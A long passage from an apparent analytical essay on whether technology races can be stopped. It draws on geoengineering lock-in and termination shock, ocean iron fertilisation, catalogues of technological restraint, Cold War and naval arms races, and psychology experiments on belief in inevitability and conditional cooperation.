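Some critics think the danger of lock-in begins with research. Cairns (2014), in *Geoengineering*, reviewed the different meanings of lock-in for this technology. Technical lock-in arises because stopping suddenly would cause rapid warming. Social lock-in arises when people who have invested in expensive equipment want to keep it running. Cairns also discusses "cognitive" lock-in, in which the way early studies frame the question makes some options look better than they would in a wider comparison. Only cognitive lock-in could occur before any equipment exists, and it is the hardest kind to measure.

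The political theorist Catriona McKinnon set out how research might turn into use. McKinnon, in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?*, describes four feedbacks, adapted from studies of other technologies:

- A programme is expensive to start, so money already committed to one makes it harder for a better alternative to get going.
- Researchers learn by doing, and newcomers cannot match what they have learned.
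- People get used to a programme and come to regard it as normal.
- The more countries have programmes, the more each gains by speeding up its own. McKinnon's comparison is the nuclear arms race.

The argument rests on McKinnon's claim that, although small experiments can show how particles form and spread, at some point the only way to test the technology is to use it on the whole planet. A research programme that must finish by cooling the Earth has no clear line between research and use. The *SAI Research Roadmap* from Reflective, an American non-profit that funds such work, partly supports this. It moves from computer models to small outdoor experiments and then to tests of how particles spread around the globe. These three phases would cost between $370 million and about $1.4 billion in total. The last phase is "monitored cooling", in which scientists check whether the effects match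 predictions as cooling begins. But the roadmap also has gates between phases where a programme can fail, so it does not have to reach the last one.

McKinnon proposes that rules for research include ways to detect lock-in and the power to slow a programme or shut it down, but does not ask for a moratorium. McKinnon also accepts that whether lock-in is under way is an empirical question, and "very far from settled". In *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Callies reached the milder conclusion that research could lead to objectionable uses, but that this is not a sufficient reason to abandon it.

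The fourth feedback looks the weakest, because countries share cooling in a way that they do not share nuclear weapons. A government might respond to a foreign programme by starting its own to have a say, but it might equally rely on the foreign one and save its money.

For *‘Slippery slope’ or ‘uphill struggle’?*, Bellamy and Healey brought 16 people to London for a day to find out what experts expected. Most were British, and they came from government, industry, universities and campaign groups. They considered four technologies, two that remove carbon dioxide from the air and two that reflect sunlight. Four mixed groups each took two of the technologies and wrote a story of how research on them might go over the next twenty years. Each technology went to two groups so that Bellamy and Healey could see where the groups' stories diverged.

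Both groups that considered stratospheric injection thought research would continue, mainly on computers, and might speed up if climate change did serious harm. Both expected any use to provoke a formal international moratorium. One group doubted that anyone would ever use the technology but still saw some risk of a country acting alone, such as China, which already has large weather-modification programmes, or a small island state that might inject particles as an act of civil disobedience. Bellamy and Healey concluded that the path from research to use was less a slippery slope than an "uphill struggle", and that governments should encourage responsible research as well as restrain it.

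This is modest evidence, since it comes from sixteen people who spent one day imagining the future, few of them from the poorer countries that might suffer most from changes in rainfall. Much of the case for an uphill struggle comes from carbon removal, which is expensive and has little to do with the free driver. The study was also published in early 2018, before large private investors had shown much interest. And a technology can be both hard to start and hard to stop. Collingridge used nuclear power stations as an example of entrenchment even though they are difficult to get approved. Bellamy and Healey cite his work and recommend keeping these technologies flexible as they develop.

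### Why a sudden stop would be dangerous

The particles offset warming from greenhouse gases but leave the gases in the air. If the particles had been offsetting a lot of warming and aircraft stopped releasing them, temperatures would climb towards the level they would have reached anyway. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) calls this termination shock and defines it as a rapid and substantial rise in global temperatures after the cooling stops. It would happen only if the cooling had been large, stopped suddenly, and did not restart for a long time.

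In climate models, about half of the eventual warming or cooling from a sudden change in the Earth's energy balance occurs within ten years. Suddenly ending 0.4 degrees of cooling would therefore add about 0.2 degrees in the following decade, which is the peak rate of warming in an optimistic scenario with deep cuts in emissions. Ending one degree of cooling would add about 0.5 degrees, roughly the peak rate in a scenario of very high emissions, on top of any warming already happening. Harsher simulations assume that geoengineering masks the warming from many decades of heavy emissions and then stops permanently. In one, published in 2007, Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira found warming up to 20 times as fast as it was then. Faster warming would leave plants, animals and farmers much less time to adapt.

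Parker and Irvine reply that researchers have mostly studied how bad the shock would be, not how likely it is. The particles fade slowly, with 92 per cent remaining after a month and more than eight months needed to lose half. The oceans also take time to warm, so temperatures would not rise appreciably if other aircraft took over within a few months. Countries could therefore guard against an attack or a local disaster by spreading their bases around the world and keeping spare aircraft. They could also end the programme safely by winding it down over about 50 years for each degree of cooling.

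McKinnon, in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, objects that this assumes decades of trust among states that have so far failed to deal with climate change. Spare fleets could start an arms race of their own, since whoever held one would have great power if the main fleet failed. McKinnon adds that some states might sabotage the main fleet to take over. The worry about trust seems stronger than the one about sabotage. A saboteur would risk harming its own climate if it failed to restart in time, and other countries with spare aircraft could take over instead.

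Parker and Irvine point out that if many countries can maintain the cooling, none of them can end it alone, which protects everyone from a sudden stop. Their reasoning implies that a country harmed by the cooling could not stop it by withdrawing, so making the system safer against termination shock also makes it harder for any one member to reverse.

Termination shock, often given as the main reason to call solar geoengineering irreversible, makes the technology's use hard to stop, which is different from making a race hard to stop. A single world agency with no rival could find itself committed to decades of flights, while two rivals could hurry to build aircraft and then agree to scrap them before releasing anything, leaving the climate unchanged. Even use could be ended gradually, though 50 years per degree of cooling is longer than most governments can plan for. Termination shock would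 become a barrier to stopping only once the cooling reached a few tenths of a degree, which would take more than ten years of flights in Smith and Wagner's programme.

### Cancelled experiments and growing budgets

In *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?*, McKinnon expected a prominent field experiment by Harvard researchers within a year or two and thought the pace might then pick up. The experiment, SCoPEx, was to release up to two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. In 2021 the team planned a first flight from northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people of the region, and environmental groups objected, and the flight did not go ahead. Harvard ended the project in March 2024. That spring Wake Smith, who co-wrote the cost study, said in Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping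 Points* (2024) that the number of scientific field experiments on the method in the stratosphere "stands at zero".

British researchers had cancelled a similar project in 2012, which would have sprayed water from a balloon at a height of one kilometre. Both cases count against the idea that research has a momentum nobody can resist. Research had created opponents of the technology as well as supporters. The physical risk was trivial, and the opponents objected largely to where the research might lead.

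In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons containing a few grams of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking for anyone's approval. It sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to offset their emissions. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit such experiments. The company moved its launches to the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about them in 2025. As with the would-be cloners, a small group seeking attention did more to provoke restrictions than to advance the technology.

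In 2024, Tennessee banned the release of substances to alter sunlight or the weather, and Florida and Louisiana passed their own bans in 2025. Some supporters of these laws falsely believe that aircraft already spray the public with chemicals in secret. The bans still show that legislators can refuse the technology, although a state law would hardly stop a federal programme or flights from another country.

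Meanwhile, funding has grown. In May 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds risky research, announced about £57 million for work on cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments. The British government said it had no plans to use the technology. ARIA also funds research into the politics of the technology. It partly funded *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, in which Möller and Young argue that scholars should take rivalry between states more seriously.

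Stardust, a company founded by Israeli scientists, raised $60 million in October 2025, bringing its total to $75 million, about as much as ARIA's whole programme. It is developing its own reflective particle and hopes to sell a complete system to governments. Smith and Wagner had argued in 2018 that profit must play no part in decisions about whether to cool the planet. The particle will earn money only if governments use it, which makes Stardust's investors the kind of vested interest that Cairns described, although governments can still refuse a contract if the investors lobby for one.

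The growth continued in 2026. In *Who funds and who pays* (2026), the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation that opposes the technology, describes a sharp rise in funding for research, outdoor experiments and advocacy. *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026), by the climate modellers Zarakas, Chay and colleagues, also reports a "marked uptick" in activity and growing private investment. This fits McKinnon's account better than Bellamy and Healey's, but worsening climate change would also attract more money, even if research had no momentum of its own. Distinguishing between these explanations would require seeing whether funders carried on after a bad result.

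Governments have agreed on very little. In 2010 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a non-binding moratorium on geoengineering. Switzerland and its allies proposed resolutions at the UN Environment Assembly in 2019 and 2024, and both failed. The second would have set up an expert group, but some governments feared that this would make the technology respectable, and African countries wanted an agreement not to use it. Lazard (2026) warns in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly seem to be looking for a strategic edge. That would be a step towards a race, but an edge in research is still far from having a fleet of aircraft to deploy the technology. Stronger evidence would be a government ordering high-altitude tankers and a rival ordering its own in response.

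### Iron in the ocean

Ocean iron fertilisation went further than solar geoengineering has, and then stopped. Plankton in some parts of the ocean lack iron but have plenty of other nutrients. Adding iron makes them multiply and take up carbon dioxide, and if they sink when they die, some of the carbon stays in the deep sea for centuries. The oceanographer John Martin reportedly joked in 1988 that with half a tanker of iron he could start an ice age.

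Scientists ran 13 field trials between 1993 and 2009. Most produced a bloom of plankton, but only a few showed much carbon sinking. In the last trial, an Indian and German team spread iron over 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean, and small crustaceans ate much of the bloom before it could sink. By then, companies such as Planktos in California had begun to plan larger releases and hoped to sell carbon credits.

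In 2008 the parties to the London Convention and the London Protocol, the treaties on dumping waste at sea, agreed in a non-binding resolution that countries should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research. In 2012 an American businessman, Russ George, worked with an Indigenous village in western Canada to put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific, partly to help the salmon. The parties responded in 2013 with a binding amendment, but a decade later it had not taken effect because too few countries had ratified it. No large research trial followed for well over ten years.

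The research had the features that McKinnon worries about: trained specialists, repeated experiments of growing size, and companies waiting for customers. It still did not lead to deployment, and the weak rules seem to have been enough. The poor results probably mattered at least as much, since nobody could sell credits for carbon that might not have sunk. Stratospheric particles are a harder test, because we already know from volcanic eruptions that they cool the planet.

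Interest in iron fertilisation has since revived. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended new research, including field trials. Exploring Ocean Iron Solutions, a group of scientists, later proposed trials over as much as 10,000 square kilometres of the north-east Pacific, which it hoped to begin as early as 2026. The long lull did not end the technology for good, because the knowledge and the specialists were still there and worsening climate change gave people a reason to try again.

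## Comparisons across many technologies

Three technologies are too few to show how often people hold back, and anyone arguing from a handful of cases can pick the ones that support their view. Some researchers have therefore collected as many examples as they could of people declining a technology that looked worth having.

### Two catalogues of restraint

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, began the longest list of possible cases of technological restraint while at the University of Cambridge. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay on the project, Maas defines restraint as a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. The list also includes long delays and technologies that people abandoned after developing them. Maas reported about 160 candidates, including restraint chosen by one actor, coordinated among several, or imposed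 by outsiders. Each has a rating for the strength of the restraint and its relevance to advanced AI, but Maas calls the ratings subjective and says that many cases need much more work.

The examples vary widely. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons that would have poisoned territory with radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, wanted a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The Soviet leadership cancelled OGAS, a planned national computer network. In England, people went without mechanised sawmills for centuries, largely because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

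Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would predict from the actors' interests, and better than people expected at the time. Forecasters should therefore be slightly more hopeful about future restraint. Maas adds that actors who held back alone often faced a long, uncertain path to any benefit, with nothing profitable to sell along the way, and that these conditions are weaker or absent for AI.

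AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, uses a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for cases in which an actor could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but declined it because of the harm to others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then answer a set list of questions about each promising one. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated and 11 it considers plausible but has not studied, from airships to fracking. It also lists three in which people seem to have passed up a gain for other reasons. In the investigated cases, the estimated value of what people gave up is very large.

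| Technology | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 |

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a 2023 summary of these three studies, Rick Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators are blamed for approving something harmful and get little credit for approving something good, so they lean towards refusal. Restraint can also reinforce itself, as adoption does in Arthur's lock-in. As countries built fewer nuclear plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the high cost gave countries another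 reason to build fewer.

Korzekwa mainly questions whether the people in a position to act were really tempted. Earlier vaccines would have saved many lives, but their makers might not have earned much more by finishing two months sooner, so the temptation could have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. The same problem applies to geoengineering, because the trillions of dollars in benefits would go to the whole world rather than to whoever carried it out.

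### Why no base rate follows

It would be useful to know what share of feasible, wanted technologies people gave up. Neither catalogue can supply that figure, because both count only cases of restraint. The number of cases without restraint is hard to find, and the count of restraint has two errors, one that makes it too high and another that makes it too low.

Restraint is easy to miss, partly because people forget technologies that nobody built. The hydrogen bomb is famous, but a proposal that a committee rejected may survive only in an archive, if anyone wrote it down at all. Maas adds that when people do remember such a proposal, they tend to assume that it could never have worked, because otherwise the government would have raced to build it.

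On the other hand, it is easy to fill a list with technologies that nobody badly wanted. A bomb that could destroy a continent adds little to an arsenal that can already destroy every city on it. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but weak batteries explain it at least as well. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg attributes the success of restrictions on human cloning simply to very low demand. Sandberg also warns that some popular examples are historically doubtful. For instance, historians have found little evidence that the Ottoman Empire comprehensively banned printing.

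A made-up example shows how much these errors can matter. Suppose that people seriously wanted 1,000 technologies and gave up 300 of them, a true rate of 30 per cent. If historians record 90 per cent of the technologies that people built but only 10 per cent of those they gave up, the records contain 630 built and 30 abandoned technologies, and the rate appears to be under 5 per cent. If an enthusiast then adds 150 ideas that nobody much wanted to the abandoned group, the apparent rate rises to 22 per cent. This is closer to the true rate only because the two errors happen to partly offset each other, and nobody knows how large either error really is.

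The unit of counting matters too. If we count technologies, nuclear weapons are one failure of restraint, but if we count states on Pelopidas's broad definition, most of the cases are successes. The date of the count also matters, because any case of restraint could still end. AI Impacts last revised its list in October 2023, before most of the recent funding for geoengineering arrived.

People who think technology is unstoppable also face a selection problem. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the conclusion. They point out that inventors often reach the same idea independently, as Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France did in 1886 when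 they discovered the modern way to smelt aluminium. But a list of simultaneous inventions contains only things that somebody invented, so it cannot show how many possible inventions nobody pursued.

Their account of the exceptions is more useful. They think restraint works when a substitute is available, as coal and gas are for nuclear power, or when the payoff takes decades, as with cloning. They also think a technology that quickly gives its owner an overwhelming advantage will eventually arrive, though governments may delay it. This could well be right, but they do not say how long a delay would prove them wrong, so no pause can refute it. Because counting cases cannot settle the question, the next best evidence comes from looking closely at races in which the rivals had a chance to stop.

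### Missiles with several warheads

Early long-range missiles carried one warhead each. In the 1960s American engineers developed MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. In *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, Kieninger (2016) uses American archives to reconstruct how the US government passed up the chance to ban them.

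The timing of a ban mattered because compliance was easier to verify before testing was finished. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, and neither military would rely on a system it had never flown. But once a side had tested enough to deploy MIRVs, a missile with several warheads looked just like a missile with one. Only on-site inspectors could tell them apart, and the Soviet Union refused to admit any. If there was a point of no return, it came somewhere in the series of tests.

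The United States first tested MIRVs on 16 August 1968. Days later, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the arms talks the two governments had been preparing did not begin until late 1969. By June of that year, the Americans had flown seven tests on their main land-based missile and planned 21 more over the next year. Gerard Smith, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, urged President Richard Nixon to offer a freeze on both MIRVs and missile defences. He warned that an agreement that left some weapons out would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon forbade Smith to propose the freeze to Moscow.

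Congress wanted a ban on MIRVs, so in April 1970 the White House proposed one that it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. It would have prohibited testing and deployment but not production, and it required on-site inspection. Only the United States had tested MIRVs, so it could have kept producing them while the Soviet Union could not have developed its own. The Soviet Union instead proposed banning production and deployment, without on-site inspection, but allowing testing, which would have let it catch up. Neither side accepted the other's proposal. The United States deployed its first MIRVs that year, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974.

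Michael Krepon, an arms control expert, thinks verification was mostly an excuse. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), he notes that a panel of senior advisers had told Nixon's government that it could monitor a test ban without on-site inspection. Hard-liners in both capitals wanted the weapon. But he also quotes William Hyland, an aide to Henry Kissinger, who doubted that Nixon could have forced a ban on the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to agree. We can't know whether Moscow would have agreed, because nobody made it a serious offer.

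Kissinger later wrote, in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, that President Johnson had decided to proceed with MIRVs and that the decision "was made irrevocable in the Nixon Administration". Part of that decision was later reversed. A 1993 treaty to remove MIRVs from all American and Russian land-based missiles never took effect, but the United States removed its own anyway, and by 2014 each of its land-based missiles carried a single warhead. The obstacle to verification had also gone, because under a treaty signed in 1991 Moscow let inspectors count the warheads on its missiles.

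The race itself did not reverse in the same way. American submarines still carry missiles with several warheads, Russia and China also have such missiles on land, and the United States could put extra warheads back on many of its land-based missiles. Removing those warheads was easy partly because the United States gave up so little by doing so.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, while pressing ahead with MIRVs, Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stocks. The government had reasons for this that did not depend on what the Soviet Union did. The military doubted that germs were a useful weapon, because they act slowly and can spread unpredictably. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and officials worried that an American programme would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

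The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme at its height. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed how large the programme was, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

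In 1978 the Soviet Union was still developing biological weapons, racing against an American programme that no longer existed. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, Soviet officials had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. A catalogue of restraint compiled that year would probably have listed biological weapons as a success for both superpowers. If people can develop a technology in ordinary-looking laboratories, a race can look finished when only one side has stopped.

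The United States did not restart its own biological weapons programme when it learned that Moscow had cheated for almost two decades, although it spent more on defences. In a stag hunt, proof that the other side was racing should have led it to race again. Giving up the weapon therefore seems to have been the better choice for the United States whatever Moscow did. Sandberg credits the strong taboo against biological weapons with slowing their spread, at least for now, despite the lack of enforcement.

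### Battleships

In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so powerful that it made every older one obsolete. That included Britain's own, so Germany could compete from a more equal start. In 1909 British ministers feared that Germany might have as many as 17 such ships by the spring of 1912, though it turned out to have nine. Newspapers and crowds demanded eight new ones for the Royal Navy, and the government ordered them.

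By August 1914 Britain had 29 of these ships and Germany had 17, but the race was largely over. Talks had failed in 1912 because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. Germany slowed down anyway because it needed the money for its army, and in 1913 its navy minister said he could accept 10 battleships for every 16 British ones. So a race can end without an agreement when one side can no longer afford it. Germany had given up this race partly to compete with France and Russia on land, so its end did little for peace.

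After the war the United States, Britain and Japan planned even larger ships. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 ended these plans. It limited the total tonnage of battleships and similar vessels in the ratio 5 to 5 to 3 for the three countries, with smaller shares for France and Italy. The five governments agreed to build hardly any new ships of this kind for ten years, and they scrapped or cancelled dozens. They could check the main limits without inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that people can see. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would accept a share of 3 if pressed.

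The limits on battleships held for almost 15 years, but the competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Gerard Smith would warn Nixon about this kind of diversion in 1969. A second treaty, in 1930, capped cruisers as well. Japan's navy had always resented the ratio, and in December 1934, after its army had seized Manchuria, the Japanese government gave notice that it would leave. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In November 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. The yards and designers had survived the pause, so the race could restart within a year.

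### Rivals who were not racing

Britain overestimated a real competitor in 1909, but by mid-1942 the United States was racing against a German atomic bomb project that had largely been given up. The American project had begun largely from fear of a German one, and in 1942 James Conant, one of its leaders, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead. The German army had concluded early that year that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and had handed most of the work to a civilian council. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that a bomb would take years, and Speer kept only a small programme to build a reactor.

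Germany spent the equivalent of about $2 million on its nuclear project, and the United States spent about $2 billion on its. American physicists achieved a nuclear chain reaction in December 1942. The Germans still had not achieved one when American troops found the last German reactor in April 1945.

By the end of 1944, American investigators had concluded from captured papers that Germany had no atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left for that reason, but almost nobody else did, and work continued through the first test in July 1945. This is weaker evidence of hysteresis, in which a race continues after its cause has gone, than it seems, because the United States was still at war with Japan and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

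The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. American politicians and journalists began to warn of a "missile gap", and Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 campaign. The table shows what Americans expected the Soviet Union to have.

| Who estimated, and when | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
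| Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist, 1958 | 1,000 in 1961 |
| US intelligence, 1958 | 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| US intelligence, June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| US intelligence, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Actual number, 1961 | about 4 |

The United States had several dozen by the end of 1961, so the gap was in its favour. The estimates fell quickly that year because new satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In *Advanced AI governance*, a 2023 research survey, Maas calls the gap a myth and attributes its persistence partly to the American military and arms industry, which stood to gain from it.

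The United States kept building after the correction and stopped only at 1,054 missiles. The Soviet Union then built faster, and by 1972 an arms agreement allowed it 1,607, as Kieninger reports. The imagined race had helped cause a real one, though the Soviet Union also had its own reasons to build, above all its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. These two cases show that a leader's claim that the other side will never stop can be very wrong when people can't see what their rival is doing.

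### What separates the races that stopped

None of the bans on Sandberg's list was completely effective, but he concludes that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority decides. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, the incentives are strong, and many parties are involved.

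The races described here fit this only in part. Battleships were expensive and visible, and five governments managed to limit them. MIRV tests were also visible, and only two governments had to agree, but both wanted the weapon and neither stopped. Biological weapons were easy to hide, which helped the Soviet Union cheat, but the United States gave them up anyway. Visibility seems to matter mainly when each side will stop only if the other does, because a side that sees little use in the weapon can stop whether or not it can see what the other is doing.

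Biologists once paused some of their own work with hardly any means of enforcement. In July 1974, leading researchers asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that combined the genes of different organisms. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. An article in The Guardian describes this as a ban followed by successful regulation, while *Advanced AI governance* lists it both as a temporary moratorium and as a mixed result of self-regulation. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the pause lasted only months, so nobody had to give up much.

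The features that seem to have helped are therefore a weapon of limited use, activity that rivals can see, few decision-makers, a cost that at least one side can't bear, and a small sacrifice. But five features that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and there are only about half a dozen races here, so almost any rule could be made to fit them. The cases also influenced each other, since the United States could give up biological weapons more easily because it had nuclear weapons. The most important feature, how much each side wanted the technology, is also the one most prone to hindsight bias, because a government that gave something up can seem never to have wanted it much. McNamara's 1963 ranking of states by motive avoided this problem because it came before the outcome, whereas the judgments in both catalogues came afterwards.

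## Experiments on belief in inevitability and on tipping points

Telling people that nobody can stop a race might help make that true by changing what they want, so that they come to like the race or stop objecting to it. It might also change what they expect of their rivals, so that they race because they think everybody else will. Case histories cannot separate these effects from everything else happening at the time, but experimenters can by randomly assigning people different information and comparing what they then say or do.

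### Warming to what seems certain

For *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Kay, Jimenez and Jost asked 288 people how desirable a victory for Al Gore or George W. Bush would be. They surveyed people at San Francisco airport, in a shopping mall and at Stanford University in the week before the US presidential election of November 2000. Each questionnaire opened with a forecast by a panel of experts who had supposedly predicted the last four elections to within 1 per cent. The forecast had five versions, ranging from a Gore lead of 51–43 to a Bush lead of the same size. Republicans rated Gore higher when he seemed more likely to win, and Democrats rated him lower when he seemed more likely to lose. The ratings of people without a party did not shift.

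The effect was fairly small. The reported statistics imply that the forecast explained about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings of Bush and 6 per cent for Gore, after allowing for party. In a second experiment, 203 Stanford students read that there was a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a very large or a small change in their tuition fees. The more likely a large rise seemed, the less they minded it, though they still preferred any cut to any rise. The likelihood of a small change had no such effect. Some of the published F values do not match their p values, so the trends within each group are less certain than the overall pattern.

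People sometimes resist a change that seems likely. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, had 76 students read that lower speed limits in cities would save lives. Some also read that their government had decided to lower the limits and that the change would definitely happen. Others read that it would happen if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Frequent drivers who were told the change was certain liked the lower limits more than frequent drivers who read nothing about a decision, and those told it was only likely liked them less. The two effects were about equal in size (standardised coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40). Students who rarely drove showed neither effect.

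A second experiment, with 258 Americans and a ban on using a phone while driving, gave the same result. Even a "quite small" chance that officials would reject the ban made people value their phones more. The effects disappeared when the ban was in India, so people were not simply inferring that a law must be sensible if it was certain to pass.

In the tuition experiment an 80 per cent chance was enough to soften people's views, but in the speed-limit experiment "very likely" hardened them, perhaps because a speed limit takes away something people are used to doing. Attention matters as well as certainty. In *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013), people also accepted restrictions when nothing drew their attention to what they were losing, or when they were too mentally busy to think about it. The 2012 experiments had only about 25 to 35 people per group, and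 neither they nor the 2002 experiments seem to have had a large preregistered replication.

In the best follow-up, *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) surveyed people outside the laboratory just before and just after a change they already expected took effect: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the presidency of Donald Trump. In all three studies, one of them preregistered, people rationalized the new situation more in the days after it began. The size of such shifts varies by issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court established them, while the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage moved opinion less.

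If these results carry over to technology races, telling people "nobody can stop this" should soften their opposition more than telling them "this will probably continue", which leaves open the possibility of stopping it. But the same tendency would help a slowdown once it took effect, because people adjust to whatever is in force. A company might fiercely resist a proposed limit on AI training, then come to accept it after it was imposed.

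### Doing what others are expected to do

Economists use public goods games to study how people respond to what they expect of others. In these games, each player earns the most by keeping their money, but the group earns the most if everyone gives. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A token was worth 1 to a player who kept it, while a token given to a common project paid 0.4 to each of the four players. Giving a token therefore cost the giver 0.6 and earned the group 1.6 in total.

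Each student filled in a table saying how much they would give for every average amount the others might give, from 0 to 20, knowing that the table could determine real payments. The table shows how each student responds to what others give, so researchers don't have to guess what the student expected them to give. Half of the students gave more when others gave more, and about a third gave nothing whatever the others did. Kocher and colleagues used the same method in three countries in 2008, and Fischbacher and Gächter used it with a larger group in 2010. These later experiments found similar types of people, but in different proportions.

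| Experiment | People | Give more if others do | Never give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues, Zurich, 2001 | 44 | 50% | about a third |
| Kocher and colleagues, United States, 2008 | 36 | 81% | 8% |
| Kocher and colleagues, Austria, 2008 | 36 | 44% | 22% |
| Kocher and colleagues, Japan, 2008 | 36 | 42% | 36% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter, Zurich, 2010 | 140 | 55% | 23% |

In a 2018 review of such experiments, Thöni and Volk put the first type at about 60 per cent and the second at about 20 per cent.

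This mixture can explain why people in repeated games usually start by cooperating and end by giving very little. Suppose one member of a group of four never gives, and the other three each give the average of what their fellow players gave in the previous round. If those three start by giving all 20 tokens, they each give 13.3 in the second round, 8.9 in the third and fewer than 3 in the sixth. Giving falls without anyone becoming greedier, because the one player who never gives lowers everybody's expectations. A single laboratory or state that races regardless of what others do might have the same effect.

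Researchers dispute how much of this is real reciprocity. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West reported in 2016 that people who knew they were playing with computers, which gain nothing from anyone's generosity, fell into much the same types. Some players may therefore be copying others or misunderstanding the game. Effects outside the laboratory can also be small. *Social Comparison and Pro-Social Behavior* reports a field experiment in which some Zurich students were told that 64 per cent of students had given to two university funds, and others that 46 per cent had. The higher figure raised the share who gave by only about 2 percentage points.

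Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, built a game closer to a technology race. Two players repeatedly chose between "Safe" development, which moved them forward one step, and "Unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Each Unsafe choice raised that player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

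Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but participants did not. A separate measure of willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either, whereas the rival's behaviour did. In the fullest analysis, which covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

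That finding comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. They also did not randomise the rival's moves, so part of the link may reflect what both players had done earlier in the same race. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result only just reached statistical significance. After a player had chosen Unsafe, a lead did not reduce those odds. And because only the player who chose Unsafe bore the risk, we can learn little from the game about risks that rivals share.

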